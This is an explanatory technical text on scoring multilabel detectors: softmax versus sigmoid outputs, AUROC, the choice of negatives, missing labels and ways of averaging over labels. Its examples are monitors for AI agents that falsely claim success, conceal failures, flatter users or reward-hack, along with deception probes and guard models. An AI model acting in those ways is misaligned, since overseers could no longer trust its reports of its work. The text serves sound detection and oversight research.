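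Lambros and Wilson say the 13% arose because the models confused this narrow category with data poisoning and general data-integrity problems, which are related but distinct. They attribute two other low figures to overlap instead. "Hidden Context Exposure" has a precision of 31%, and many of its incidents also involve prompt injection, because attackers expose an application's hidden instructions to write a better attack. "Cross-Modal Safety Bypass" has a precision of 44%. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits that category, but it also fits misinformation and weaponised abuse.

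A third possible cause is incidents that belong to none of the categories, which made up roughly 38% of the human-checked sample. The paper says in one place that the models put 2,394 incidents out of scope, and in another that the classifier never gives that answer. If it never does, every incident that belonged to no category became a false positive for some category, which would lower precision even if no two categories overlapped.

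A reviewer could separate these causes by marking every label that applies to each incident the classifier wrongly filed under a category. If that category is a valid second label, the single-label format caused the error. If it doesn't apply, the classifier was wrong, and allowing several labels would not help.

### Softmax and sigmoid outputs

Softmax and the *sigmoid*, the function in the probe's formula, both start from a model's raw outputs, called *logits*. With z_k as the logit of class k, the scores are

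softmax score of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

sigmoid score of class k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Softmax divides by a sum over all the classes, so each score depends on every logit, whereas a sigmoid score depends only on the logit of its own class. For example, a model might output the logits 0, 3, 3 and 0 for a transcript that contains both a false claim and concealment.

| | None | False claim | Concealment | Flattery |
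|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.024 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.024 |
| Separate sigmoids | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.500 |

As with the bowl of apples and oranges, softmax keeps both behaviours below 0.5, while with sigmoids both pass easily. (The other two outputs land exactly on 0.5, so the threshold would have to be a little higher to leave them out. A multilabel model also has no need for a "none" output, since it can leave every label unflagged.)

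Lowering the softmax threshold to 0.4 would flag both behaviours here, but softmax still couldn't distinguish a transcript that clearly shows both from one that shows only faint signs of either. Subtracting 5 from every logit, for example, gives −5, −2, −2 and −5. This lowers the sigmoid scores for the two behaviours to 0.119 but leaves the softmax scores unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

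This also affects rankings, and therefore AUROC. Suppose another transcript has only moderate signs of concealment, with logits 0, 0, 1.5 and 0. Its softmax score for concealment is 0.599, higher than the 0.476 of the transcript in the table. The transcript in the table has much stronger evidence of concealment, but softmax divides its score between concealment and a false claim. The sigmoid scores rank the two correctly, with 0.818 for the moderate transcript and 0.953 for the one in the table.

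Replacing softmax with sigmoids after training is unreliable because softmax training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. The training labels have to change as well. In the usual form of training, each logit moves in proportion to the target minus the score. If the transcript in the table is labelled only "false claim", softmax training pushes the false-claim logit up by 0.524 units and the concealment logit down by 0.476, which teaches the model to ignore concealment that is present. With both labels and separate sigmoids, training pushes both logits up by 0.047. If annotators instead chose one of the two labels by coin flip, softmax training would settle at about 0.5 for each behaviour. Those scores correctly predict how often annotators will choose each label for such transcripts, but they don't show whether both behaviours are present.

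GLiGuard (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), a small model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content, uses both softmax and sigmoid functions. It uses softmax to classify a text as safe or unsafe, where exactly one answer is right. For 14 harm categories, it uses a separate sigmoid for each label and a threshold of 0.5. If no label reaches the threshold, the model outputs the highest-scoring one, so it always gives at least one label. One of the options is "benign", and under the rules for combining the model's outputs, any other label makes a prompt unsafe. A prompt could thus count as unsafe because violence scored 0.30 and "benign" scored 0.25. The published benchmarks test only the final verdict of harmful or harmless, so they don't show how well the model finds a second or third category.

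### Exact match and per-cell accuracy

Accuracy has two common definitions when items can carry several labels. *Exact match* is the share of items for which the whole set of labels is right. *Hamming accuracy*, or per-cell accuracy, is the share of correct cells in a table with one row per item and one column per label.

Neither exact match nor Hamming accuracy solves the problem of unequal classes. A program that flags nothing in the invented collection has an exact match of 94.5%, the same as the accuracy of always answering "none". Its Hamming accuracy is 97.8%, because only 650 of the table's 30,000 cells for the three behaviours should say "yes". Both measures rank this program above three detectors that each find 80% of their cases and flag 5% of the transcripts without the label. The detectors find 520 of the 650 labels, but their Hamming accuracy is 94.7%, and their exact match is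 84.9% if their errors are independent.

A classifier that flags nothing gets an exact match equal to the share of items without any label, and a Hamming accuracy of 1 minus the average prevalence of the labels. The Hamming accuracy can be very high even when most items are positive. More than half of the annotations in BeaverTails mark an answer as unsafe, so flagging nothing would get an exact match of only 44.6%. But the 312,266 harm labels fill just 6.7% of the cells, so the Hamming accuracy would be 93.3%. The 80.8% for answering "no" to every question about the chest scans in CT-RATE was also a per-cell accuracy.

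Adding rare labels makes Hamming accuracy even higher. If the evaluator of the invented collection added 11 behaviours that never occur, flagging nothing would score 99.5%, even though it would still detect nothing. Hamming accuracies from label lists of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

Exact match also gives no credit for a partly correct answer. On a transcript that contains both a false claim and concealment, a detector that finds only the false claim scores the same as one that finds neither. Exact match treats each combination of labels as a separate class, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of labels. Hinduja, Canavan and Aathreya (2020), in *Impact of Action Unit Occurrence Patterns on Detection*, counted the combinations in two video collections in which annotators had marked 12 facial movements in every frame. One collection contained 457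 different combinations and the other 1,692, and most of them appeared in fewer than 50 frames. Turning such data into a multiclass task, with one class per combination, would create hundreds of rare classes.

The most common combination in both collections was no movement, which made up about 37% of frames in one and 7% in the other. A program that flagged nothing would have got those same scores for exact match. An exact match score of 40% would therefore be only slightly better than flagging nothing on the first collection, but far better on the second.

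### Merging classes, dividing items and choosing one destination

Some evaluators try to remove the overlap, for example by merging categories. *Falcon* (2025), a safety test built from questions about images, combines child abuse and animal abuse into one "abuse" category, partly because too many categories would make accurate judgments harder to learn. Merging works when nobody needs the distinction, but a team that handles child abuse does need it. Merging also rarely removes all the overlap. *Falcon* still has separate categories for fraud, economic harm and illegal activity, and an ordinary investment scam fits all three.

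Another way is to divide the items. Volkov and colleagues drew a box around each labelled object and cut out 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one. A single label suits these crops much better, though one object can still have two, as a woollen cardigan does. Dividing the items also changes the task. The accuracy of EVA-02, the best model on whole images, fell from 91.43% to 77.81% on the crops, probably partly because they lack the surrounding context. Someone could similarly label each message in a transcript separately, but a reader may only be able to see concealment by comparing the final report with everything before it.

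The best reason to force a single label is that each item must go to one place. Suppose a company has one team for false reports and another for omissions, and wants only one team to open each transcript. It could send every transcript with a false claim to the first team. Each transcript then has one correct destination, including the 100 with both behaviours, and a perfect classifier can reach 100% accuracy. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and expected cost all suit this task, because sending a transcript to the wrong team is an error. The company has to set the rule before annotation starts. Otherwise annotators will resolve the overlaps in their own ways, and 100% accuracy will again be out of reach.

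The number of transcripts sent to each team is still a poor measure of how often a behaviour occurs. Under this rule the omissions team receives 100 transcripts, although 200 contain concealment. The same undercounting can happen when researchers combine datasets. MALT is a collection of 10,919 AI-agent transcripts from the evaluation organisation METR. METR (2025) warns that one run can have several labels, so the label counts do not add up to the number of runs. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) merged part of MALT with ten other datasets on reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test without doing the intended task. They gave each run one category. When a run had several labels, they chose by a fixed order, with sabotage first, then hardcoded solutions, then bypassed constraints.

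The order of priority cannot change the answer to the main question, whether a run contained any reward hacking, but it does affect the results for each category. A run that both bypassed constraints and hardcoded its solution counts only as a hardcoded solution, which leaves fewer examples of environment exploitation, the category for bypassed constraints. That category had at most 43 examples, and the detectors' accuracy on it ranged from 54% to 79%.

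A company can avoid this loss by storing every label and calculating the destination from them. If it later decides that omissions should take priority, it can change the rule without rereading the transcripts.

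## Building and scoring one detector per label

A company that stores every label for every transcript can also build and test a separate detector for each label. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question, answers it for every transcript, chooses the negatives (transcripts without the label) to test against, trains or prompts a detector, keeps the raw scores, and computes AUROC from them.

### Writing the question and labelling the items

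A good question is specific enough to settle borderline cases before anyone starts labelling. "Was the assistant dishonest?" is too vague to detect false claims of success. A better question is whether the assistant's final report claims something was done when the record shows that it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues wrote similarly specific definitions for their three labels. For instance, concealment and equivocation apply only to known problems, and the result of code run in one turn counts as known only from the next turn. An agent that fails and reports the failure gets none of the labels.

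Annotators then have to answer every question for every item, including items that already have another label. Zhang and colleagues' scheme doesn't quite meet this requirement because it gives each misleading event one primary type. A transcript with several events can still get several labels, but a single statement that is both false and evasive gets only one, and could be counted as a negative example for the other label's detector.

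People will also disagree about some answers. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for five kinds of harmful Polish text. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, and each text got seven or eight ratings on average. The researchers trained the classifier on the share of raters who chose each category, so it could learn that a text was controversial. They needed yes-or-no answers for testing, so they counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of its raters said it did. This gave 3,401 labels on 3,104 harmful texts.

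### Getting a score from a detector

Positives (items with the label) are often scarce, so researchers create some. Zhang and colleagues had few real examples of concealment and equivocation, so they used a language model to write deceptive and honest versions of dialogues from 12 scenario templates. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which argues for targeted deception detectors, instead uses pairs of system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for honesty and the other for one of 16 kinds of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment or forgery. Another 34 pairs vary the wording of the contrast between honesty and dishonesty, to test whether it affects a probe's performance.

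An evaluator can also ask a language model the yes-or-no question directly. Before answering, the model computes a logit for every possible next token, and the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" can serve as a score. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) shows the value of this score for activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Earlier tests had found these oracles close to chance at detecting sycophancy, and many of them tended to answer "No" to everything. On one sycophancy task, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its logit difference gave an AUROC of 0.83, which means it ranked the cases fairly well but had a badly placed cut-off. Rewording the question also changed its AUROC less than its accuracy.

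### AUROC as a count of ordered pairs

Suppose a detector gives three positives the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negatives the scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a positive with a negative. The positive at 0.9 scores above all four negatives. The other two positives each score above three negatives and below the one at 0.8. The detector therefore orders 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 10/12, or 0.833. In general,

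AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls.

| Threshold | Item newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Positive | 1/3 | 0 |
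| 0.8 | Negative | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | Positive | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | Positive | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | Negative | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.2 | Negative | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | Negative | 1 | 1 |

Each positive moves the curve up by 1/3, and each negative moves it right by 1/4. Each move right adds a strip whose height is the current TPR, the share of positives that score above that negative. The four strips have heights of 1/3, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is ¼ × (1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1), which is again 10/12.

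AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so evaluators can use it to compare detectors that score on different scales. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares logistic-regression probes with probes that use the difference between the average activations of positives and negatives. Only the logistic-regression scores are centred on zero, so no single threshold would have been fair to both. The paper uses AUROC as its main measure of detection.

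AUROC also avoids a small mismatch in the testing of Bielik Guard. A text counts as positive for a label if at least 60% of its raters chose that label, but the classifier flags any text it scores above 0.5. A classifier that predicted the raters' shares perfectly would score a text with 55% agreement at 0.55 and flag it, which would count as a false positive. Its AUROC would still be 1, because every positive text would score higher than every negative one.

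### Why prevalence does not change AUROC

If the test set instead contains ten copies of each negative, there are 40 negatives and 120 pairs. The detector orders 100 of those pairs correctly, so AUROC is still 0.833. But precision at a threshold of 0.4 falls from 0.75 to 3/13, or 0.23, because the detector now flags ten negatives instead of one, along with the same three positives.

*An Evaluation Protocol for Subtype-Specific Breast Cancer Event Prediction* uses AUROC as its main measure because it is "insensitive to varying class proportions". It also reports accuracy, balanced accuracy and four other rates, because a single number for both classes loses information. AUROC is also convenient for comparing a detector's results on two test sets with different prevalences.

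AUROC can still be unreliable when there are few positives. If the positive at 0.4 had scored 0.05, AUROC would have fallen from 0.833 to 0.583, however many negatives there were.

### Detectors with only yes-or-no output

If a detector outputs only "yes" or "no", AUROC equals balanced accuracy. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves this by counting pairs. A pair is in the right order if the detector flags the positive and not the negative, which has a probability of TPR × TNR. It is a tie if the detector flags both or neither. Therefore

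AUROC = TPR × TNR + ½ × [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR] = (TPR + TNR) / 2

For the seven original scores, a threshold of 0.5 gives a TPR of 2/3 and a TNR of 3/4, so the AUROC of the yes-or-no answers is 0.708. A threshold of 0.4 gives 0.875, which is higher than the 0.833 from the raw scores because two wrongly ordered pairs become ties and get half credit. If one detector gives scores and another gives only yes-or-no answers, the comparison therefore depends partly on how well someone chose the second detector's threshold. Muschelli suggests it may be fairer to choose the best threshold for the first detector too, then compare error rates.

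Software can also treat ties differently. In Muschelli's example, TPR is 50/85 and TNR is 52/84. Most packages report an AUROC of 0.604, but one command in the statistics program Stata gives ties no credit and reports 0.364, which equals TPR × TNR, or g-mean². Because guessing scores 0.5, this makes a detector that is better than guessing look worse than guessing.

### The theoretical case for separate detectors

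False claims and concealment often occur together, so it might seem wasteful to decide on each label separately. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues (2015), in *Consistent Multilabel Classification*, prove that for many metrics nothing is lost, provided that the probability of each label is known. Their result covers any metric that is a ratio of two weighted sums of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Hamming accuracy, precision and F1 all fit. Write η_m(x) for the probability that item x has label m. For these metrics, the best possible classifier flags label m when

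η_m(x) > δ

The threshold δ is the same for every label if the metric is micro-averaged, but each label has its own threshold if it is macro-averaged.

Flagging one more transcript for concealment adds one flag and, on average, η_m(x) hits, whether or not the transcript also contains a false claim. The other labels affect the decision only by helping determine the best threshold. For micro-averaged F1, Koyejo and colleagues' formula sets this threshold, δ, to half the best F1 any classifier could achieve. If the best achievable F1 is 0.6, the best rule flags every label whose probability is above 0.3.

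Applying a threshold to each label separately may not maximize exact match, the share of transcripts whose labels are all correct. Suppose a transcript has a 40% chance of containing no problem, a 30% chance of containing only a false claim, and a 30% chance of containing both a false claim and concealment. The probability of a false claim is then 60%, and the probability of concealment is 30%. Thresholds of 50% give "false claim only", which is right 30% of the time, but "none" would be right 40% of the time. A team that needs the whole set of labels to be right has to model how the labels combine.

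AUROC is also outside the family, since it doesn't depend on a single threshold. But ranking items by η_m(x) gives the highest AUROC any score can reach, and this ranking again requires only the label's own probability.

### What separate detectors can miss

In practice, a detector has to estimate η_m(x) from limited data. Koyejo and colleagues note that links between labels may help with the estimate. The invented collection has only 50 flattery transcripts, and a detector trained on those alone might do worse than one that also learned from 400 false claims how reports can depart from the record. A common compromise is to train one model on all the labels and have it produce a separate score for each.

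A joint model may also be better when the classes exclude each other. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model lists of random numbers with averages of 300, 350 and so on up to 700, then trained probes to identify the average from the model's activations. A joint softmax probe chose the right one of the nine classes 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. The researchers also tried one-versus-rest probes, each of which separates one class from all the others, and found them "less efficient", but gave no figures.

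The order of the classes may explain this. A linear probe's score rises steadily in one direction, but a probe for 500 has to score the middle of the range high and both ends low. If the activations lay on a straight line, the probe would rank the classes on one side above the 500s and those on the other side below them, for an AUROC of about 0.5. A joint probe only has to give 500 a higher score than it gives each of the other classes. The real activations lie along a curve, so a linear probe can separate the middle classes better than it could on a straight line.

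The same problem could affect a team that grades flattery as mild, moderate or severe. It matters less for false claims, concealment and flattery, which are not points on one scale. A joint softmax probe would also be unsuitable for these labels because they can overlap.

### Choosing the negatives

Changing the number of negatives does not affect AUROC as long as they are the same kind of item, but changing the kind does. The false-claim detector for the invented collection has 9,600 negatives. Most are ordinary transcripts, and 150 have a different label. The AUROC for the whole set is the average of its AUROCs against each group, weighted by the number of items in the group. These might be:

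| Negatives | Transcripts | AUROC against this group |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 9,450 | 0.99 |
| Concealment only | 100 | 0.60 |
| Flattery only | 50 | 0.90 |
| **All negatives** | **9,600** | **0.985** |

A detector could produce this pattern if it mostly recognised that something was wrong with a report. It would find problem transcripts easily but could barely tell a false claim from concealment. Its AUROC would be 0.70 if the evaluator used only the 150 negatives with another label. It is best to report both 0.985 and 0.60, because the first is more relevant to a team that wants to find suspicious transcripts among ordinary ones, and the second to a team that wants to know which behaviour occurred.

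Hard negatives can also show that a detector has learned the wrong thing. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and asks whether the assistant shares it. The positives are replies that agree with a false belief. If every negative were a disagreement, a detector that recognised agreement, whether or not the belief was true, would have an AUROC of 1. Bajwa and Poesio therefore made 29% of the negatives honest agreements with a true belief. The agreement detector would get all of these wrong, but its AUROC would still be (1 + 0.71)/2, or 0.855, which could pass for a good result. Its AUROC against the honest agreements alone would be 0.5.

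For deception, Bajwa and Poesio trained the probe on pairs in which the assistant's words are identical and only the system prompt differs, describing the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probe uses only the activations at the assistant's words, because the system prompt gives away the answer. It can't use topic, length or wording to tell the two apart. It could still learn to recognise the effect of the instruction instead of an intention to deceive, but they base their conclusions on test sets built in other ways.

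The choice of negatives matters in training as well. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trains sentence encoders, models that convert text to lists of numbers for comparing meanings. The untrained encoders had a mean AUROC of 0.679. Training only on pairs of matching answers lowered it to 0.650. Adding answers to unrelated questions as negatives raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. An encoder can often tell answers to different questions apart by topic alone, so it learns less from those negatives.

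When positives are very scarce, training on many more negatives than positives can also help. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares this with training on equal numbers of each. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on MASK, a test of honesty in language models. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall slightly in both ranges.

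### Missing labels

Some examples labelled as negatives are positives that annotators missed. Suppose annotators had labelled the 100 transcripts with both behaviours as concealment only. The false-claim detector would then have 300 labelled positives and 9,700 labelled negatives, but 100 of those negatives would contain a false claim.

A perfect detector scores all 400 false claims above everything else. If the 100 unmarked ones are spread evenly among the 400, each marked one scores above all 9,600 real negatives and, on average, half of the unmarked false claims. AUROC is therefore 9,650/9,700, or 0.995. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, the detector may flag only about 10 of the 9,700 claims labeled negative. A threshold that lets through only about 10 of the 100 unmarked false claims also lets through only about 10% of the marked ones. TPR falls from 100% to about 10%, while AUROC barely changes.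 At an FPR of 1%, TPR would be 97%.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove a general version of this result. If a share π of the marked positives and a share π′ of the marked negatives are really positive, their formula gives

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (π − π′) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here π is 1 and π′ is 100/9,700, so a true AUROC of 1 becomes 0.995. Wrong labels shrink the distance between each detector's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor, so on average they do not change which detector ranks higher.

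But this assumes the mislabelled items are a random sample of their true class, and here they all contain concealment too. Consider a detector that recognises every false claim except those accompanied by concealment, which it can't distinguish from ordinary transcripts. With correct labels, its AUROC is 0.875. With the faulty labels, its AUROC is 1 and its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 100%. The evaluator would choose it over the perfect detector because it misses the same false claims that the annotators missed.

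Missing labels can affect training too. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that training to maximise AUROC on such data has the same optimum as training on correct labels, if the mistakes are random within each class and the loss function (the penalty that training minimises) is symmetric. A loss is symmetric if the penalties for a score and for its negative always add up to the same constant. Logistic regression's loss is not symmetric, so the guarantee does not cover ordinary linear probes. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) notes that even when the optimum is the same, label errors can affect what a model learns from a finite amount of data.

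Missing labels are especially likely when someone merges datasets that were each labelled for a different behaviour. A transcript from a concealment dataset may contain false claims that nobody checked for. The evaluator should mark its false-claim label as unknown rather than negative, and leave the transcript out of the false-claim AUROC until someone has checked it.

Rereading the marked negatives with the highest scores also helps. In the example, the perfect detector's 100 highest-scoring negatives are the 100 with missing labels. An evaluator comparing several detectors should reread the top negatives from all of them, because correcting only the mistakes that one detector found would favour that detector.

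### Guard models with a score per category

A guard model is a classifier that screens a language model's prompts or answers for harmful content. According to *Taxonomy*, part of the documentation for Mozilla.ai's library of guard models, some models return a single verdict or a category code, while others return an independent score for each category. Some never return an overall risk score. If a model gives only verdicts, the best an evaluator can do is calculate balanced accuracy at the developer's threshold.

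Bielik Guard gives each of its five categories a separate sigmoid score. Mozilla.ai's library, according to its page *Bielik Guard*, flags each category that scores above a default threshold of 0.5 and uses the highest of the five scores as the overall risk score. An evaluator who wants an AUROC for each category needs to save all five scores.

Wróbel and colleagues report the following results for the larger of their two models. The prevalences are for the full dataset, and the test set has the same distribution.

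| Category | Prevalence | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 13.0% | 0.993 | 0.915 |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 0.992 | 0.879 |
| Vulgarities | 6.0% | 0.977 | 0.750 |
| Crime | 4.5% | 0.971 | 0.716 |
| Hate and aggression | 14.4% | 0.934 | 0.667 |

Hate has the lowest AUROC even though it is the most common category, so rarity can't be the reason. Wróbel and colleagues point instead to the subjectivity of hate speech judgments.

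AUROC can also help check what changed between two versions of a model. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the whole difference between versions 1.0 and 1.1 to a corrected threshold for crime. But the smaller model's AUROC on a set of 520 toxic prompts fell from 0.974 to 0.959, and moving a threshold can't change AUROC, so the model's scores must have changed too.

The false positive rate depends heavily on the choice of negatives here too. The smaller model wrongly flagged 0.63% of harmless prompts from real users. Mozilla.ai measured a false positive rate of 21.2% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest is in English and the model was built for Polish, so the language probably accounts for some of the difference.

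GLiGuard also gives each harm category its own sigmoid score, and it takes the category names as input along with the text. Zaratiana and colleagues explain that the model's internal representation of each category draws on the text and on all the other categories in the list. The model can therefore use links between labels even though it scores each one separately. Adding or removing one category could also change the scores of the others, so an evaluator should test the model with the same list it will have in deployment.

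GLiGuard's category training labels are a weaker point because GPT-4.1 generated them, and only for the unsafe examples. Zaratiana and colleagues therefore describe the category task as weakly supervised. They also tested letting any harm category overrule the model's main verdict that an answer is safe. This raised macro-averaged F1 from 88.9% to 91.0% on HarmBench, a set of adversarial tests, but lowered it from 75.0% to 74.3% on XSTest, because the category scores were sometimes high for harmless text that contained alarming words.

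## Averaging over labels

A set of detectors produces one AUROC per label, and an evaluator who wants to compare two such sets usually has to combine the values into one. *Macro-averaged AUROC* is their plain mean. With K labels,

macro AUROC = (1/K) × Σ AUROC_k

Bielik Guard's five AUROCs, for example, average 0.973. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Macro-AUC in Multi-label Learning* (Wu, Li and Yin, 2023) describes this mean as widely used for multilabel tasks. The paper's formula gives tied pairs no credit, like the Stata command in Muschelli's example. This matters if scores tie often, as they do when a language model rates transcripts from 1 to 10.

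### Macro, weighted and micro averages

The macro average gives flattery, with 50 transcripts, as much weight as false claims, with 400. According to *Consistent algorithms for multi-label classification with macro-at-k metrics* (Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2024), equal weights keep an evaluation from ignoring rare labels. The paper reports that on datasets with very many labels, deleting the rare ones from the training data barely lowers popular metrics such as precision@k, the share of correct labels among the k that a model ranks highest for an item. The deletion does affect macro averages.

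A *prevalence-weighted average* weights each label by its number of positives. Suppose the detectors for the invented collection have AUROCs of 0.98 for false claims, 0.96 for concealment and 0.61 for flattery. The macro average is 0.85, but the weighted average is

(400 × 0.98 + 200 × 0.96 + 50 × 0.61) / 650 = 0.945

because flattery accounts for only 50 of the 650 labels. If the false-claim and flattery detectors swapped AUROCs, the macro average would still be 0.85 and the weighted average would drop to 0.746. The choice hardly matters when all the labels have similar AUROCs. Bielik Guard's weighted average is 0.972.

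A *micro average* pools all the labels into one AUROC. It treats each combination of a transcript and a label as a separate case, which gives 30,000 cases, 650 of them positive. These form about 19.1 million pairs of a positive and a negative case, but only a third of the pairs compare two scores from the same detector. The rest compare scores from different detectors, such as a concealment score with a flattery score, which makes sense only if both detectors use the same scale.

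Two extreme cases show what can go wrong. In the first, every detector separates its positives from its negatives perfectly, but the false-claim detector scores its positives 0.9 and its negatives 0.5, while the other two score their positives 0.4 and their negatives 0.1. In the second, each detector outputs the prevalence of its label (0.04, 0.02 or 0.005) for every transcript.

| | AUROC of every detector | Macro average | Weighted average | Micro average |
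|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detectors on different scales | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.874 |
| Detectors that output the prevalence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.683 |

The perfect detectors lose points because the 250 true cases of concealment and flattery score 0.4, while the 9,600 transcripts without a false claim score 0.5. The useless detectors gain points because the micro average rewards giving false claims, the more common label, higher scores than flattery. Calibrating the scores would put them on the same scale, but it would not bring the useless detectors' 0.683 down to 0.5, because a constant score equal to the prevalence is already calibrated.

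A micro average is still reasonable for a team that puts the alerts from all its detectors in one queue sorted by score, because the order of that queue depends on how scores from different detectors compare. For some metrics, the choice of average makes no difference. Schultheis and colleagues note that the share of wrong answers has the same form under either kind of averaging.

A public contest shows one advantage of ranking each label separately. In 2018 Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, asked entrants to score comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for six kinds of toxicity, including threats, insults and identity-based hate. It first judged entries by log loss, which depends on how close each score is to the correct answer of 0 or 1, as well as on the order of the scores. *toxic comments classification*, a copy of the contest description, records that the organisers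 changed the metric on 30 January 2018 because the dataset had changed. They switched to "mean column-wise ROC AUC", the macro average of AUROC over the six labels.

*Kaggle* (2018), an entrant's account of the contest, approves of the switch because teams had been spending effort on "silly post-processing" to improve their log loss. The new test data had a slightly different distribution, so a team might have improved its log loss by multiplying all its threat scores by 0.8. This scaling leaves the macro-averaged AUROC unchanged, though it can change the micro-averaged AUROC.

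### Averages for mutually exclusive classes

When every item belongs to exactly one class, an evaluator can still compute a *one-versus-rest* AUROC for each class, with all other items as negatives. Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, compare the classes two at a time instead. For classes i and j, let A(i|j) be the probability that a random item of class i gets a higher score for class i than a random item of class j does. A(j|i) uses the scores for class j, so it can have a different value. Their measure, M, is the plain average over all ordered pairs of classes:

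M = 1 / (K × (K − 1)) × Σ A(i|j), over all i ≠ j

The one-versus-rest AUROC of class i averages the same A(i|j) values, but weights each rival class by its size. In the invented collection, again treated as four exclusive classes, the false-claim detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against ordinary transcripts, 0.60 against concealment and 0.90 against flattery. Its one-versus-rest AUROC was 0.985 because nearly all the negatives were ordinary. If a filter removed all but 100 of the ordinary transcripts, that AUROC would fall to 0.816 without any change in the scores. M weights the three comparisons equally, so their average is 0.83 before and after the filter. Both approaches give the same result if all classes are the same size.

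Mullick, Datta and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Performance Indices for Imbalanced Data Classification*, prove that the mix of classes in the test set also affects the one-versus-rest average, but not the pairwise one, when classifiers output only a class. They also show that both averages depend on the number of classes. In their example, a classifier that gets 60% of each class right has a one-versus-rest average of 0.70 with three classes and 0.77 with six. Some of that rise is justified, since guessing gets 33% right with three classes and only 17% with six.

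Hand and Till's own example is harder to defend because the classes are equally spaced along a line, so each new class is far from most of the existing ones and easy to tell apart from them. If neighbouring classes are one standard deviation apart, Hand and Till's formulas give an M of 0.76 for two classes and 0.88 for five, while the best possible accuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.51. A high M for many classes may come largely from pairs that are easy to tell apart. In a test on eight datasets, M and accuracy ranked three kinds of classifier differently on four.

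M is the better choice for comparing results across datasets with different mixes of classes. One-versus-rest suits cases where the test set already has the mix expected in use and the evaluator wants to know how well a detector separates its class from all the others. M doesn't work for overlapping labels, because a transcript with both a false claim and concealment would be on both sides of the comparison between those two labels.

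### Weak labels behind a good average

The AUROCs 0.98, 0.96 and 0.61 average 0.85, and so do three AUROCs of 0.85. But a team with the first set has two excellent detectors and one that is only slightly better than guessing. A *power mean* distinguishes the two sets:

power mean = ((1/K) × Σ AUROC_k^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the plain mean. Lower values of p give more weight to the worst labels, and as p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest AUROC. With p = −5, the uneven set gets 0.73 and the even set still gets 0.85. The uneven set's three AUROCs become 1.1, 1.2 and 11.8 when raised to the power −5, so the flattery label accounts for most of the sum.

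A power mean can still hide one bad label among many good ones. If 19 labels have an AUROC of 0.98 and one has 0.5, the plain mean is 0.956 and the power mean is 0.82. The power mean would be the same if all 20 detectors were mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.82 each.

Jigsaw used a power mean in its second contest, in 2019, to average over groups of people instead of labels. The contest dealt with models that score harmless comments as toxic because they mention an identity, such as being gay or Muslim. For each of nine identities, the organisers computed three AUROCs:

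| Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|
| Mention the identity | Mention the identity |
| Do not mention it | Mention the identity |
| Mention the identity | Do not mention it |

A model that gives comments too high a toxicity score because they contain the word "gay" will do badly when the harmless comments mention that identity and the toxic ones do not. For each row of the table, the organisers took the power mean over the nine identities, with p = −5. The final score was the average of these three power means and the ordinary AUROC for all comments. Slides from Data Council describe the same combination and report that more than 3,000 teams took part.

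Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.70 for the ninth in one of the three comparisons. The plain mean over the identities is 0.922, and the power mean is 0.888. Compared with a model that has 0.95 throughout, the weak group lowers the final score by 1.5 points under the power mean and 0.7 under the plain mean. The power mean therefore gives teams more reason to fix the problem, but a reader still can't tell from the final score which group the model fails.

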